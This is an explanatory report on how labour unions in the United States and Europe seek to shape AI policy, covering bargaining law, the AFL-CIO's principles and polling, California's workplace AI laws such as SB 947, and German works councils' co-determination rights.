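# Labour unions' positions on AI safety, oversight and the sharing of gains

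## What unions are and how they influence AI policy

A trade union, or labour union, is an organisation of workers that negotiates pay and working conditions with employers. Unions have bargained over new machinery since the nineteenth century. Their interest in artificial intelligence (AI) now covers software that rates and dismisses workers, programs that can do part of a member's job, data centres that members build, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which some of their developers call dangerous. Unions respond through contracts, strikes, legislation, elections and the investment of retirement savings. Their influence depends on who belongs to a union, whom its agreements cover and what the law requires employers to discuss.

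### Unions, federations and works councils

Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and an employer. It produces a collective agreement, a contract that sets pay and conditions for everyone in the jobs it covers, whether or not they have joined the union. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*, which compares 38 mostly rich countries, counts an organisation as a union only if it takes part in collective bargaining. This definition includes some professional associations and excludes organisations that depend on the employer.

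A federation unites many unions and speaks for them in politics. The main one in the United States, the AFL-CIO, has 65 member unions and represents nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports only 14.7 million members across all American unions, including large ones outside the federation. The two numbers are not comparable because the bureau counts people currently in a job.

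Unions inside a federation keep a good deal of independence. In the DGB, Germany's largest federation, individual unions such as the metalworkers' IG Metall have considerable autonomy, according to worker-participation.eu. A federation's statement on AI therefore does not reliably predict what each of its unions will sign or oppose.

A works council is separate from a union, and all the employees of a workplace elect it, whether or not they are union members. The law gives it the right to be informed, to be consulted and, on some matters, to block a measure. Works councils are common in Germany and several of its neighbours. The United States has no equivalent, so an American workplace without a union usually has no elected body that management must talk to about new software.

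### Bargaining at one firm or for a whole industry

In most OECD countries outside Europe, unions negotiate with one firm at a time. In much of Europe, an employers' association signs an agreement for an entire industry, which covers every worker at its member firms. Some governments extend the agreement to firms outside the association. The OECD found that the share of workers covered has stayed high only where multi-employer agreements are widespread, including in countries where few workers are union members.

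Collective agreements can cover far more workers than belong to unions, and Swedish hotels and restaurants are an extreme case. *Kollektivavtalstäckning och arbetsmarknadens organisationer 2025*, Ljunglöf's report for Sweden's National Mediation Office, found that 28% of the industry's employees belonged to a union while collective agreements covered 84%. Ljunglöf infers that employers, through their associations, are the main reason coverage stays high.

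The level of bargaining matters for technology because firms compete. A firm that accepts limits on monitoring software, or promises to keep staff whom a machine could replace, may have costs that its rivals avoid. An industry agreement applies the same terms to most of them. American law allows bargaining with a group of employers, but every employer in the group and the union must consent.

Union membership differs widely between countries. The British figures below come from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026).

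| Country | Employees in a union | Covered by a collective agreement | Source of the membership figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.0% (2025) | 11.2% (2025) | U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| United Kingdom | 22.4% (2025) | 39.9% of jobs (2025) | Department for Business and Trade |
| Germany | 14% (2024) | less than half | OECD data in Ljunglöf |
| Sweden | 66% (2025) | 88% (2025) | Ljunglöf |

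The German number is the least certain. Germany publishes no official estimate, and IW Köln (2026), an economic research institute, gives 14.8% or 16.6% for 2023 depending on which survey it uses. Older union figures imply more than 19%, but they include many retired members. The British coverage figure also depends on the source. The 39.9% in the table comes from employers' returns, but only 26.1% of employees say that a union agreement affects their pay and conditions.

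Unions are much stronger in government than in business. In the United States, 32.9% of public employees are members, compared with 5.9% in the private sector. In Britain, the shares are 48.5% and 12.1%. Unions are weaker still in some of the industries that make software or were early to buy it. American membership is 1.3% in professional and technical services, which includes much of the computing industry, and 0.8% in finance. Even in Sweden, information and communication has the lowest coverage of any industry, at a little over half. Across the OECD, the average share of employees in a union halved from 30% in 1985 to 15% in 2023/24.

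### Contracts, strikes, bills, elections and pension money

The contract is unions' oldest and most precise tool. It can require notice before an employer introduces a system, set severance pay for anyone the system displaces, or ban a particular use. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas won extra severance for workers laid off because of technology, and the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents American dockworkers, has a contract that bans fully automated equipment. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) attributes the recent push for such clauses to lax federal oversight. But a union contract binds only the employers that sign it, and most American workers aren't covered by one.

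Unions can back their demands with strikes, because stopping work costs the employer money. American law limits when and why they can do so. A union that wants to change a contract must give 60 days' notice, and its members must keep working until both the notice period and the contract have ended. *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, a summary from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces private-sector labour law, lists striking over issues unrelated to employment terms among the things a union may not do. Hotel staff can therefore strike over the software that sets their shifts, but a strike by the same staff to make an AI developer stop training a model would be hard to defend legally.

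Laws can cover workers who have no union contract. In California and some other states, outside groups such as unions can sponsor bills. The union supplies the idea and often the draft, a legislator introduces the bill, and the union lobbies for it. Broadband Breakfast reported that, with federal action stalled, the AFL-CIO is seeking safeguards through state legislation as well as bargaining. But a federal law or order can preempt state laws, stopping states from making or enforcing their own rules. In the AI framework he unveiled in March 2026, President Trump asked Congress for such preemption. Unions also lobby to stop bills. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its 900,000 members to urge their elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centres.

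Unions also endorse candidates, which means recommending them to members. Politicians value an endorsement mainly for the volunteers who knock on doors and the money from political funds that come with it. American workers can decline to fund part of this work. Even where a contract requires everyone in the bargaining unit to pay dues, those who object to full membership need pay only the share spent on representation, and 27 states forbid such requirements. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, says that workers trust unions more than political parties or technology companies. She has an interest in saying so, but her claim explains why a federation might expect its advice on AI to influence voters.

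Unions also have a less visible influence through retirement savings. Union representatives sit on the boards of many pension funds, and a fund that owns shares can vote and propose resolutions at company meetings. Trustees have a legal duty to the people whose pensions they manage, so they must be able to justify such steps as prudent investment. These savings also give unions a stake in how AI companies finance themselves. In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) asked the US Treasury secretary to investigate the AI sector's debts. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, AFT president Weingarten (2026) called the sector's opaque financing a threat to members' retirement security.

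### Which technology decisions American employers must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act covers most private-sector employees, while other laws cover public employees such as state-school teachers. The Act requires an employer to bargain with its workers' union over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Borg-Warner* (1958) that the duty to bargain is limited to those subjects. Either side may refuse to bargain over anything else, and neither has to make concessions even on the compulsory subjects.

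That formula doesn't mention machines, so the courts have had to ask what kind of decision a new technology represents. Two precedents lead to different answers. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees, who would do the same work under similar conditions. The company wanted to cut labour costs, and its business carried on as before. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court allowed a firm to close part of its operations without bargaining over the decision, because it concerned the direction of the business and affected the terms of anyone's job only indirectly. The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* preserves both rules. It lets an employer change the "scope and direction" of the enterprise unilaterally, but says it may be difficult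 to tell when a change is of that kind.

Applied to AI, the test depends mainly on the employer's motive. A company that hands its call-centre work to a chatbot to give the same customers the same answers for less money resembles the manufacturer in *Fibreboard*. A company that uses AI to develop a product it could not make before has a good case for deciding alone. Many decisions will do both. The closest modern precedent is *Regal Cinemas* (2003), in which a federal appeals court found that the employer should have bargained over cinema projectionists' jobs, partly because it had installed the automatic equipment years before the layoffs, which suggested that the real purpose was to save wages. As of early 2026, the Board had issued no decision on layoffs caused by AI.

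Unions have a clearer right to bargain over monitoring, at least for cameras. The Board held in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997) that hidden cameras in the workplace are a working condition, and unions can argue that the same applies to software that tracks keystrokes or time away from a task.

Where the employer may decide alone, it must still bargain over the effects, such as who is laid off first, how much notice they get, and what severance or retraining they receive. By then the decision has been made, so the union has little left to trade. Even a full duty to bargain is much weaker than a veto, because the employer may put its last offer into effect if honest negotiation reaches a deadlock, or impasse. The union does gain time and a right to relevant information, which matters when staff cannot see how the software works.

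A union can also give up its right to bargain in a contract. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause that lets the employer make certain changes during the contract's term, and the Board has repeatedly changed how specific the clause must be. In 2024, it dropped a rule from the first Trump administration that had favoured employers (Placeres, 2024). Since then, a union loses its right to bargain only if it has "clearly and unmistakably" waived it, so a general clause that never mentions AI is unlikely to be enough.

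That could change again. Republicans gained a three-member majority on the Board in 2026. The National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for July 2026* (2026) described this as a path to revisiting decisions on bargaining obligations and other subjects. The new majority's first significant reversal concerned employees' misconduct during protected activity and did not change the duty to bargain, according to the National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026). Some unions have withdrawn novel cases for fear of an unfavourable precedent, so the contract is the safer place to settle the matter.

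### Two meanings of "safety" and two of "oversight"

Much confusion in this debate comes from different uses of words such as "safety". When National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, calls AI unsafe, it means hospital software that calculates how many hours of nursing a patient needs or automates the handover between shifts. Its members argue that the software misses what an experienced nurse would see. Their concern is workplace safety, which means protecting workers and the people in their care from injury or bad decisions in a particular job.

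In December 2026, Weingarten called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". Frontier safety means measures against harm on that scale, such as humans losing control of an AI system or a model helping someone build a mass-casualty weapon. Unlike workplace hazards, these could harm people who never work with the system.

"Oversight" also has a workplace meaning and a public one. In the workplace, it means that a person reviews a system's decisions. The AFL-CIO wants humans to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 95% of the 1,200 or so workers in its own survey agreed. Public oversight means that a government body reviews the developer. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, Donnelly (2026), secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, called for a regulator and a licensing regime for AI. A country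 could have either kind of oversight without the other. Licensing a developer doesn't ensure that a person reviews an app's decision to dismiss a warehouse worker, and reviewing dismissals gives a manager no say in how a laboratory trains its next model.

### The range of union positions

The AFL-CIO seeks legal limits on automated management. German unions and works councils focus more on negotiating how employers introduce a system into the workplace. National Nurses United wants qualified staff to keep making the decisions they are trained to make. Unions of writers, performers and journalists ask for consent and payment when companies use their members' work, voices or likenesses.

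The building trades want the data centres built. In *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, a Labor Day report for NPR, Hsu found them enthusiastic about the boom, and an IBEW official told Hsu that the union has contracts extending years into the future. The United Auto Workers' president, Shawn Fain, has focused on who gets the profits. At an event with Senator Bernie Sanders, covered in Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, he demanded a "fair share" for the working class.

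The president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) wants the most dangerous AI development paused, but the union also runs a training academy for teachers that works with technology companies. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the union $23 million, according to Futurism.

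## Legal limits on automated management in the United States

The AFL-CIO accepts employers' use of AI to set shifts, rank employees or spot errors, but it wants a person to be accountable for any decision about someone's job. Shuler, its president, called the labour movement "not anti-technology" but "anti-greed" in a speech that Broadband Breakfast reported. The federation and its state affiliates have made the most progress on this demand in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their bill in October 2025 and signed a narrower one in September 2026.

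### Why unions want a person to decide

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. It usually relies on an automated decision system, which is software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation used in decisions about people.

An employee who thinks a dismissal is unfair can normally ask the manager for reasons, dispute them and complain to an agency or a court. That process breaks down when nobody in the company can explain the decision. One union member in an AFL-CIO focus group feared that companies would answer "nobody made that decision. It was the AI", according to *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* in People's World. Even if software is no worse than managers, it will get some cases wrong, and the people it wrongs need someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

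Unions also argue that current systems make mistakes a person would catch. Their letter to Newsom, EFF's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), cites Amazon Flex delivery drivers who reported losing their work over traffic jams and locked apartment buildings, and nurses who lost access to staffing apps after missing shifts because of illness. These are workers' own accounts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, costing some drivers a bonus. It also describes a product that scores groups of employees on a "Union Vulnerability Index" so that an employer can plan its response to organising.

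It is harder to say how often software decides alone. The unions rely on a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a commercial résumé site, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers said they let it make the final decision. The survey is reasonable evidence that some managers do this, but a weak basis for estimating how common it is.

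### The AFL-CIO's eight principles

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated October 15, sets out eight principles for lawmakers and employers. They would require the following:

1. Employers would negotiate the adoption of new technology with unions. If AI eliminated jobs, workers would get advance notice, income support, retraining and help finding other work. Employers could not use surveillance to detect or punish union organising.
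2. Workers would know what data their employer collects and would have to opt in. A human would review automated decisions, and workers could appeal those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Employers would test systems before and during use.
3. AI developers would need creative workers' explicit consent, and would have to pay them, before training a model on their work.
4. Training for AI would run through union programmes and partnerships between unions and employers, including registered apprenticeships.
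5. Governments that fund AI research would have to involve workers and unions from the start.
6. Employers would explain AI decisions in terms that workers can understand. Workers could use their professional judgement to override a system without facing retaliation. Companies whose systems harm people would be liable for significant financial penalties.
7. Public agencies would not buy AI that is unsafe, harms their staff or makes services worse, and they would negotiate with unions before introducing tools that affect the work.
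8. The law would bar systems that exclude people because of race, gender, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It would also punish the use of AI to undermine elections.

The first principle goes well beyond current labour law, which lets employers make some decisions about automation without bargaining. The core of the federation's position is in the second and sixth principles, which cover human review, a right of appeal and a right to override the software. But the document leaves out details a statute would need, such as how long the notice should be or what a reviewer must check. It also has no mechanism for preventing layoffs, although the federation objects to using AI to "jettison millions of workers from their jobs".

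None of the eight principles deals with catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At their launch, however, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" in a statement the AFL-CIO released.

### What the 2026 survey found

In May 2026 the AFL-CIO published a survey it had sponsored to test support for the principles, conducted by the polling firm David Binder Research. Shuler said it covered about 1,200 workers, but People's World reports a mid-April sample of 1,164 registered voters, including an oversample of 364 union members, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Registered voters include people who aren't working, so "workers" is imprecise.

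The survey's most popular proposal, with 95% support, was to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on matters affecting an individual's employment. A proposal to "advance guardrails against misuse of AI in the workplace" got 92%, and 85% wanted workers to have a say in how technology for their jobs is designed. Stronger union contracts in general got 75%, the lowest of any protection.

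Such wording is hard to disagree with, since few people would defend "misuse" and none of these items mentions a drawback, such as higher prices or slower decisions. The survey shows that the idea of a human decision-maker is popular, including among Republicans, but not how much people would give up to have one.

The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* also reports that 94% think workers should know if AI monitors them. Only 7% of those with jobs say their employer has told them how or when AI monitors them, and 70% say their employer has not, though some of that 70% may work for employers that don't use AI monitoring.

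The federation's claim that workers "overwhelmingly trust unions" on AI is too strong. Unions got a positive rating from 38% of voters and a negative one from 12%, so half gave neither. Their positive rating was still much higher than those of the Democratic Party (17%), the Republicans (10%) and employers (6%).

### SB 7 and Newsom's veto

The California Federation of Labor Unions, the AFL-CIO's state affiliate, represents 2.3 million union members. It sponsored SB 7, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that the legislature passed in September 2025. The final text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), applied to independent contractors as well as employees.

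SB 7 required employers to give workers written notice at least 30 days before first using an automated decision system that would affect them. The requirement covered decisions on pay, schedules, promotion, task allocation and most other parts of a job. The notice had to identify the kinds of data the system used and who had built it. Employers also had to keep a current list of their systems and tell job applicants if software would help choose between them.

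The bill had stricter rules for discipline, dismissal and "deactivation" (cutting off a worker's access to a platform such as a delivery app). An employer could not rely solely on software for these decisions. If it relied mainly on software, a human had to review the result along with any other relevant information, and the worker could ask for a copy of the last 12 months of data behind the decision. SB 7 also banned employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input for any employment decision.

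Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. In his veto message (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025), he agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers. But he objected that the notice rules would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and that the ban on customer ratings would remove a useful way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see how forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency worked before adding a new law.

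The objection to the notice rules had some merit. The bill defined an automated decision system broadly enough to include ordinary scheduling software, so many employers would have sent notices about tools that had never harmed anyone. But without advance notice, workers may not know a system exists before it harms them, or even afterwards.

Union leaders responded by putting electoral pressure on Newsom. At a February 2026 press conference in Sacramento, Shuler and Gonzalez appeared with union leaders from Iowa, Georgia, North Carolina and Nevada. Gonzalez warned that Newsom would face questions about AI if he ran for president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers*. His office replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protected workers.

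### What SB 947 dropped and what it added

McNerney's second bill, SB 947, dropped the advance notice, the notice to job applicants and the ban on customer ratings. But the June 2026 version would have required a human to conduct an "independent investigation" before a dismissal that relied mainly on software, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have banned employers from basing employment decisions on predictions of workers' behaviour, and it still covered independent contractors.

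The legislature removed all of this before the final vote. An earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages, but the bill that passed did not. The Assembly approved it by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). Newsom signed it on September 30, and it applies from July 1, 2027. The table compares the vetoed bill with the signed text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

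| | SB 7 (vetoed, 2025) | SB 947 (signed, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | 30 days | None |
| Notice to job applicants | Yes | None |
| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Allowed |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Output that a reviewer cannot confirm | No specific rule | Employer may not use it |
| Data on request | Copy of the last 12 months | "Meaningful, objective description" |

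The signed law improves on SB 7 in one way, by barring employers from acting on a result that their reviewer cannot confirm. But dropping coverage for contractors is a serious loss. Delivery drivers and nurses who find work through apps are often independent contractors, so the law excludes many of the people whose stories the unions used to argue for it.

### How the law would treat a dismissal for absences

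Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies "primarily" on software, it must have a human corroborate the decision, notify the employee and describe the data used on request. If the software plays a smaller part, none of these duties applies. The law doesn't define "primarily", so the Labor Commissioner and the courts will have to decide what it means.

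The National Law Review gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. Suppose such software at a warehouse recommends dismissing an employee who missed ten shifts in three months. A manager who approved the recommendation without looking at it would break the law by relying solely on the software.

The employer therefore asks someone in human resources to corroborate the result. The employer cannot use the flag as grounds for dismissal if the personnel file shows that the employee was on protected leave, but the dismissal can go ahead if the file shows ten unexplained absences.

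This check could be superficial. The reviewer may use personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or interviews, but the law also accepts the data that the system used. A reviewer who recounts the same ten absences on the same timecards has arguably corroborated the result, even if the time clock was faulty. The independent investigation in the June version would probably have required more.

When the employer tells the employee about the dismissal, it must also give them a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It must name a contact for questions and for requesting a description of the data, and explain that the employer may not retaliate.

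The employee can then ask for the description. A useful one would list the dates the system counted as absences, so the employee could point out that one was a public holiday and another an approved swap. But the employer doesn't have to hand over the records, the system's score or the name of its vendor, and the law sets no deadline for a reply. The law also doesn't create the right of appeal that the AFL-CIO's second principle calls for. The employee can argue with the contact person, but the employer has no duty to reconsider.

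An employee who suspects a violation can complain to the Labor Commissioner but cannot sue under SB 947. The commissioner, the state attorney general or a local prosecutor may enforce the law. Each violation carries a $500 penalty. The commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). In an enforcement case, once the other side shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

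This makes the vague word "primarily" less of a problem, but only in cases that reach court. An employer that considers its software a minor factor will send no notice, and without the advance notice in SB 7, the employee may never learn that software was involved. The law will probably work best at companies that already keep careful records and in workplaces where a union or whistleblower can find out which systems managers use.

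Employers and unions can also opt out of SB 947 through a collective agreement that explicitly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A union could use this to replace the statutory process with something stronger, such as a right of appeal to an independent arbitrator.

### Layoffs, emotion detection and bathrooms

Newsom signed several other workplace AI bills on the same day, including one on clinical decisions in health care. SB 951, on layoffs, changed the most in the legislature. A state law known as Cal-WARN already required employers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs. As introduced, SB 951 would have required a separate 90-day notice for jobs lost to AI, at a threshold that the law firm Ogletree Deakins called "notably low". By April the bill also barred employers from discharging the affected workers during those 90 days,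 according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). Thomson Reuters (2026) describes the weaker version of late June, and the National Law Review gives the thresholds in the signed law.

| SB 951 | Early 2026 | June 2026 | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days | 60 days | The 60 days that Cal-WARN already required |
| Size of layoff | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 workers in 30 days | 50 workers in 30 days, at sites with 75 or more |
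| Role of AI | Whole or main cause | Whole cause | Whole or substantial cause |

The signed law does not extend any worker's notice period. If a company with 200 employees replaced 30 of them with AI, the original bill would have given those workers 90 days' notice. Under the signed law they get none, because the layoff is too small for Cal-WARN to apply.

SB 951 is now mainly a disclosure law. From January 1, 2027, employers must disclose in Cal-WARN notices when AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. They must also list the number, occupations and locations of the affected workers, the tasks being automated and the type of technology. The National Law Review reports that California's Employment Development Department will publish summaries. These could give unions and economists better evidence on displacement. But employers decide what to report as the cause,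 and some economists told the Los Angeles Times that it is hard to tell whether AI is the main reason for a layoff.

AB 1883 also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans employers from using AI surveillance to recognise, infer or predict a worker's emotional state, or to collect data from a worker's nervous system. The law exempts tools that ensure safety, but the scope of this exemption is unclear. A camera that checks whether a truck driver is drowsy seems likely to qualify. An employer might also argue that a system that detects anger qualifies because it prevents violence.

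AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). As of February, the bill would have let workers remove surveillance devices when they entered bathrooms and certain staff areas, with a $500 penalty for employers that violated it. AB 1331 should also apply from January 1, 2027, since most California laws take effect on the January 1 after signing unless they set another date (GovBuddy, 2026). Neither surveillance law depends on the size of the employer's layoffs or on how much a manager relies on the software.

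### Employers' objections and the unions' replies

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947. Its coalition argued that the bill covered businesses of every size and even low-risk software, and that any misstep would lead to expensive litigation. It also warned that the bill would discourage the development of tools that reduce bias in decisions about staff. This last objection should be taken seriously, because human managers also discriminate, and a well-tested system could be fairer than some of them.

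The unions replied that SB 947 leaves such tools legal. An employer can still use software to rank staff or find rule violations, and must add a human check only when it disciplines or dismisses someone. The unions argued that automated systems differ from earlier management methods in their speed, scale and secrecy, so one badly designed rule can harm thousands of people before anyone notices. Gonzalez also rejected the suggestion that unions negotiate the rules with business groups, because she believed those groups wanted no rules at all.

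The final amendments left enforcement to public officials, which addressed much of the Chamber's complaint about litigation but not its complaint about breadth. The definition of an automated decision system is almost the same as in SB 7, and a restaurant with five employees has the same duties as Amazon. But the duties arise only when the employer relies primarily on software to punish or dismiss someone, which a small restaurant will rarely do.

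The software industry group BSA objected that SB 947 would add "yet another framework" to existing rules on automated decisions. SB 947 reduces some of this overlap by letting employers that send the notices it requires skip similar ones under other state laws, but businesses covered by California's privacy law must still follow the privacy agency's separate rules.

The opponents of SB 947 included associations of cities, counties and school administrators, as well as companies. The bill applies to both public employers and companies, so the dispute was partly between public-sector unions and the bodies they bargain with.

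### Why unions oppose federal preemption

Federal preemption could still override the California laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instructing the US attorney general to try to overturn state laws that fail to advance America's "global AI dominance" (St. Paul Union Advocate, *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails*, 2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the attorney general would need to convince a court. A federal statute of the kind Trump requested in March 2026 could override state laws directly.

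Supporters of preemption argue that a company operating nationwide should not have to follow different AI rules in each state. Unions don't object to national rules as such. In April 2026, 40 organisations wrote to Congress asking for federal legislation that would be "a floor, not a ceiling" (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). Congress would set minimum protections for all workers, and states could add stronger ones. The signatories feared that a single fixed standard would soon be obsolete because the technology changes quickly.

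The signatories included the AFL-CIO, its technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the Service Employees International Union. Civil rights and consumer groups also signed, as did Encode AI, which also campaigns on frontier safety. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, signed after the letter went to Congress. No building trades union signed in its own name. The letter didn't endorse a bill or specify what the federal minimum should contain, which probably made it easier for such a varied group to agree.

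Unions also have a tactical reason to defend state laws. They have won more legislation in the states than in Congress, and a law in California gives affiliates elsewhere a model to copy. When Newsom signed the bills, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO called on her state to act, in a statement released by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). But this strategy depends on friendly legislatures, and Minnesota's legislature adjourned in May 2026 without passing AI protections for workers.

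By the time of the April letter, Congress had declined several times to pass preemption, with members of both parties opposed. The administration hasn't changed its position. According to Shuler, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and promoted "self-regulation" the day before Newsom signed the California bills. The same conflict affects state laws on frontier developers. SB 947's rules don't apply until July 2027, so Congress or a court could block them before they take effect.

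## Negotiated control of technology in Europe and Asia

California's SB 947 gives employees a check on software that their employer has already chosen. Many European unions want to help decide earlier whether to buy a system, what it may record and how managers may use the results. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, wants workers to have a stake in how employers adopt AI and in "whether this should happen at all", according to its *Lessons from education unions building power on AI*.

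*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, a Social Europe article by two scholars, argues that workers should negotiate over the software that manages them. Unions have long negotiated pay, hours, workloads and discipline. If an employer buys software that sets targets and shifts, the software's settings decide those matters, and the results look like technical necessities. A union could win a limit on the length of shifts and still lose control of how hard its members work during them. The article concludes that inviting workers to comment shortly before installation gives them no real influence. It also argues that staff know about bottlenecks and hazards that a distant buyer would miss.

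Negotiated control of workplace technology predates AI. Since 1983 a Belgian national agreement has required employers planning a major investment in new technology to explain it in writing and consult employee representatives about its effects on jobs, health and training, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025). Belgian employers still make the final decision, which German employers sometimes cannot do.

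### What German works councils can block

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have held that a device qualifies if it can record what an identifiable employee does, even if the employer has no plans to use the data. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court confirmed that this requirement covers attendance records in an ordinary Excel spreadsheet. Most workplace AI tools have individual logins and keep a history of use, so they usually qualify too.

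A 2021 reform added rights that mention AI by name. Employers must tell the council about planned uses of AI in good time, and the council can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. The council normally has to show that it needs an expert, but the law treats one as necessary when the council has to assess AI. The two sides must still agree on the expert, the task and the fee.

These rights have three limits. First, a council's power to block a system depends on whether the employer can use it to monitor staff, not on whether it uses AI. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, largely because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts. A council would have a much stronger case against a company account that logs every query.

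Second, German councils cannot veto job cuts, so they have less power over software that replaces workers than over software that monitors them. If AI leads to a major reorganisation at a company with more than 20 employees, the employer must negotiate with the council over whether and how to proceed, but it can go ahead without a deal. The council can only force the employer to agree a "social plan", which usually sets severance pay.

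Third, employees have to elect a council before they can use any of these rights. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have one, although these tend to be large and employ a much bigger share of the workforce.

### When a council objects to an AI tool

Suppose an insurer wants software that transcribes customers' calls and gives each call-centre worker a weekly score. The insurer must inform the works council during planning. The council hires an expert, who finds that the software gives lower scores to workers who take longer calls, including those from customers with complicated claims.

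The council can propose a works agreement, a binding contract with the employer, instead of rejecting the product. The agreement might let managers see scores only for whole teams, require transcripts to be deleted after 30 days and ban the use of scores in disciplinary cases. The insurer might reply that it needs individual scores to decide who should get training.

If the insurer and the council cannot agree, the insurer is not allowed to switch the system on. If it switches the system on anyway, the council can ask a labour court for an injunction. Either side can also take the dispute to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If the sides cannot agree on a chair, the court appoints one.

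The board first looks for a compromise. If that fails, its members vote without the chair, and if they tie, the chair votes in a second round. The decision has the same force as a works agreement. It might allow individual scores to be used for training but not for dismissals. Either side then has two weeks to argue in court that the board exceeded its discretion.

The council's power is strong but not absolute, since the board can approve a tool that the council opposes. If talks deadlock, an American employer can impose its last offer, but a German employer has to persuade a neutral chair, which gives the insurer a reason to offer reasonable terms from the start.

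### What EU law requires of employers

Most European workers have no comparable right to block monitoring software. The EU's AI Act classifies many workplace systems as high-risk, including those that select job applicants, evaluate staff or influence promotions and dismissals. Most of the Act's duties fall on the companies that develop these systems. Employers' main duties are to inform workers before using such a system and to ensure human oversight, according to *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament (Pape, 2026).

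Even these duties are not yet in force, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027. Littler (2026), an employment law firm, notes the delay in its survey of nearly 500 European executives, lawyers and personnel managers, 94% of whom said they already used AI in personnel or employment law work. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

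Two other EU laws partly fill the gap. The Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps a right to have a human review important automated decisions, but it doesn't protect a warehouse worker whose ordinary employer uses similar software. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to Capital's *Curierii și șoferii care lucrează prin aplicații sunt vizați de noi reguli* (2026). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly everyone and restricts fully automated decisions. But it is a privacy law, and as the Social Europe article points out, an employer can handle data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets.

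The GDPR also lets workers request their personal data, which can help them prove that a system treated them unfairly. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, could weaken this right. One proposal would let employers resist requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The European Trade Union Institute tested the amendments against four past cases of workplace data abuse. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, it found that victories like the Uber drivers' in Amsterdam in 2023 could become harder to win. That case forced Uber to disclose information about its automated decisions. The institute is the research arm of the union movement, so it has an interest in the result, but its concern follows directly from the proposed wording.

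### The ETUC's demand for a directive

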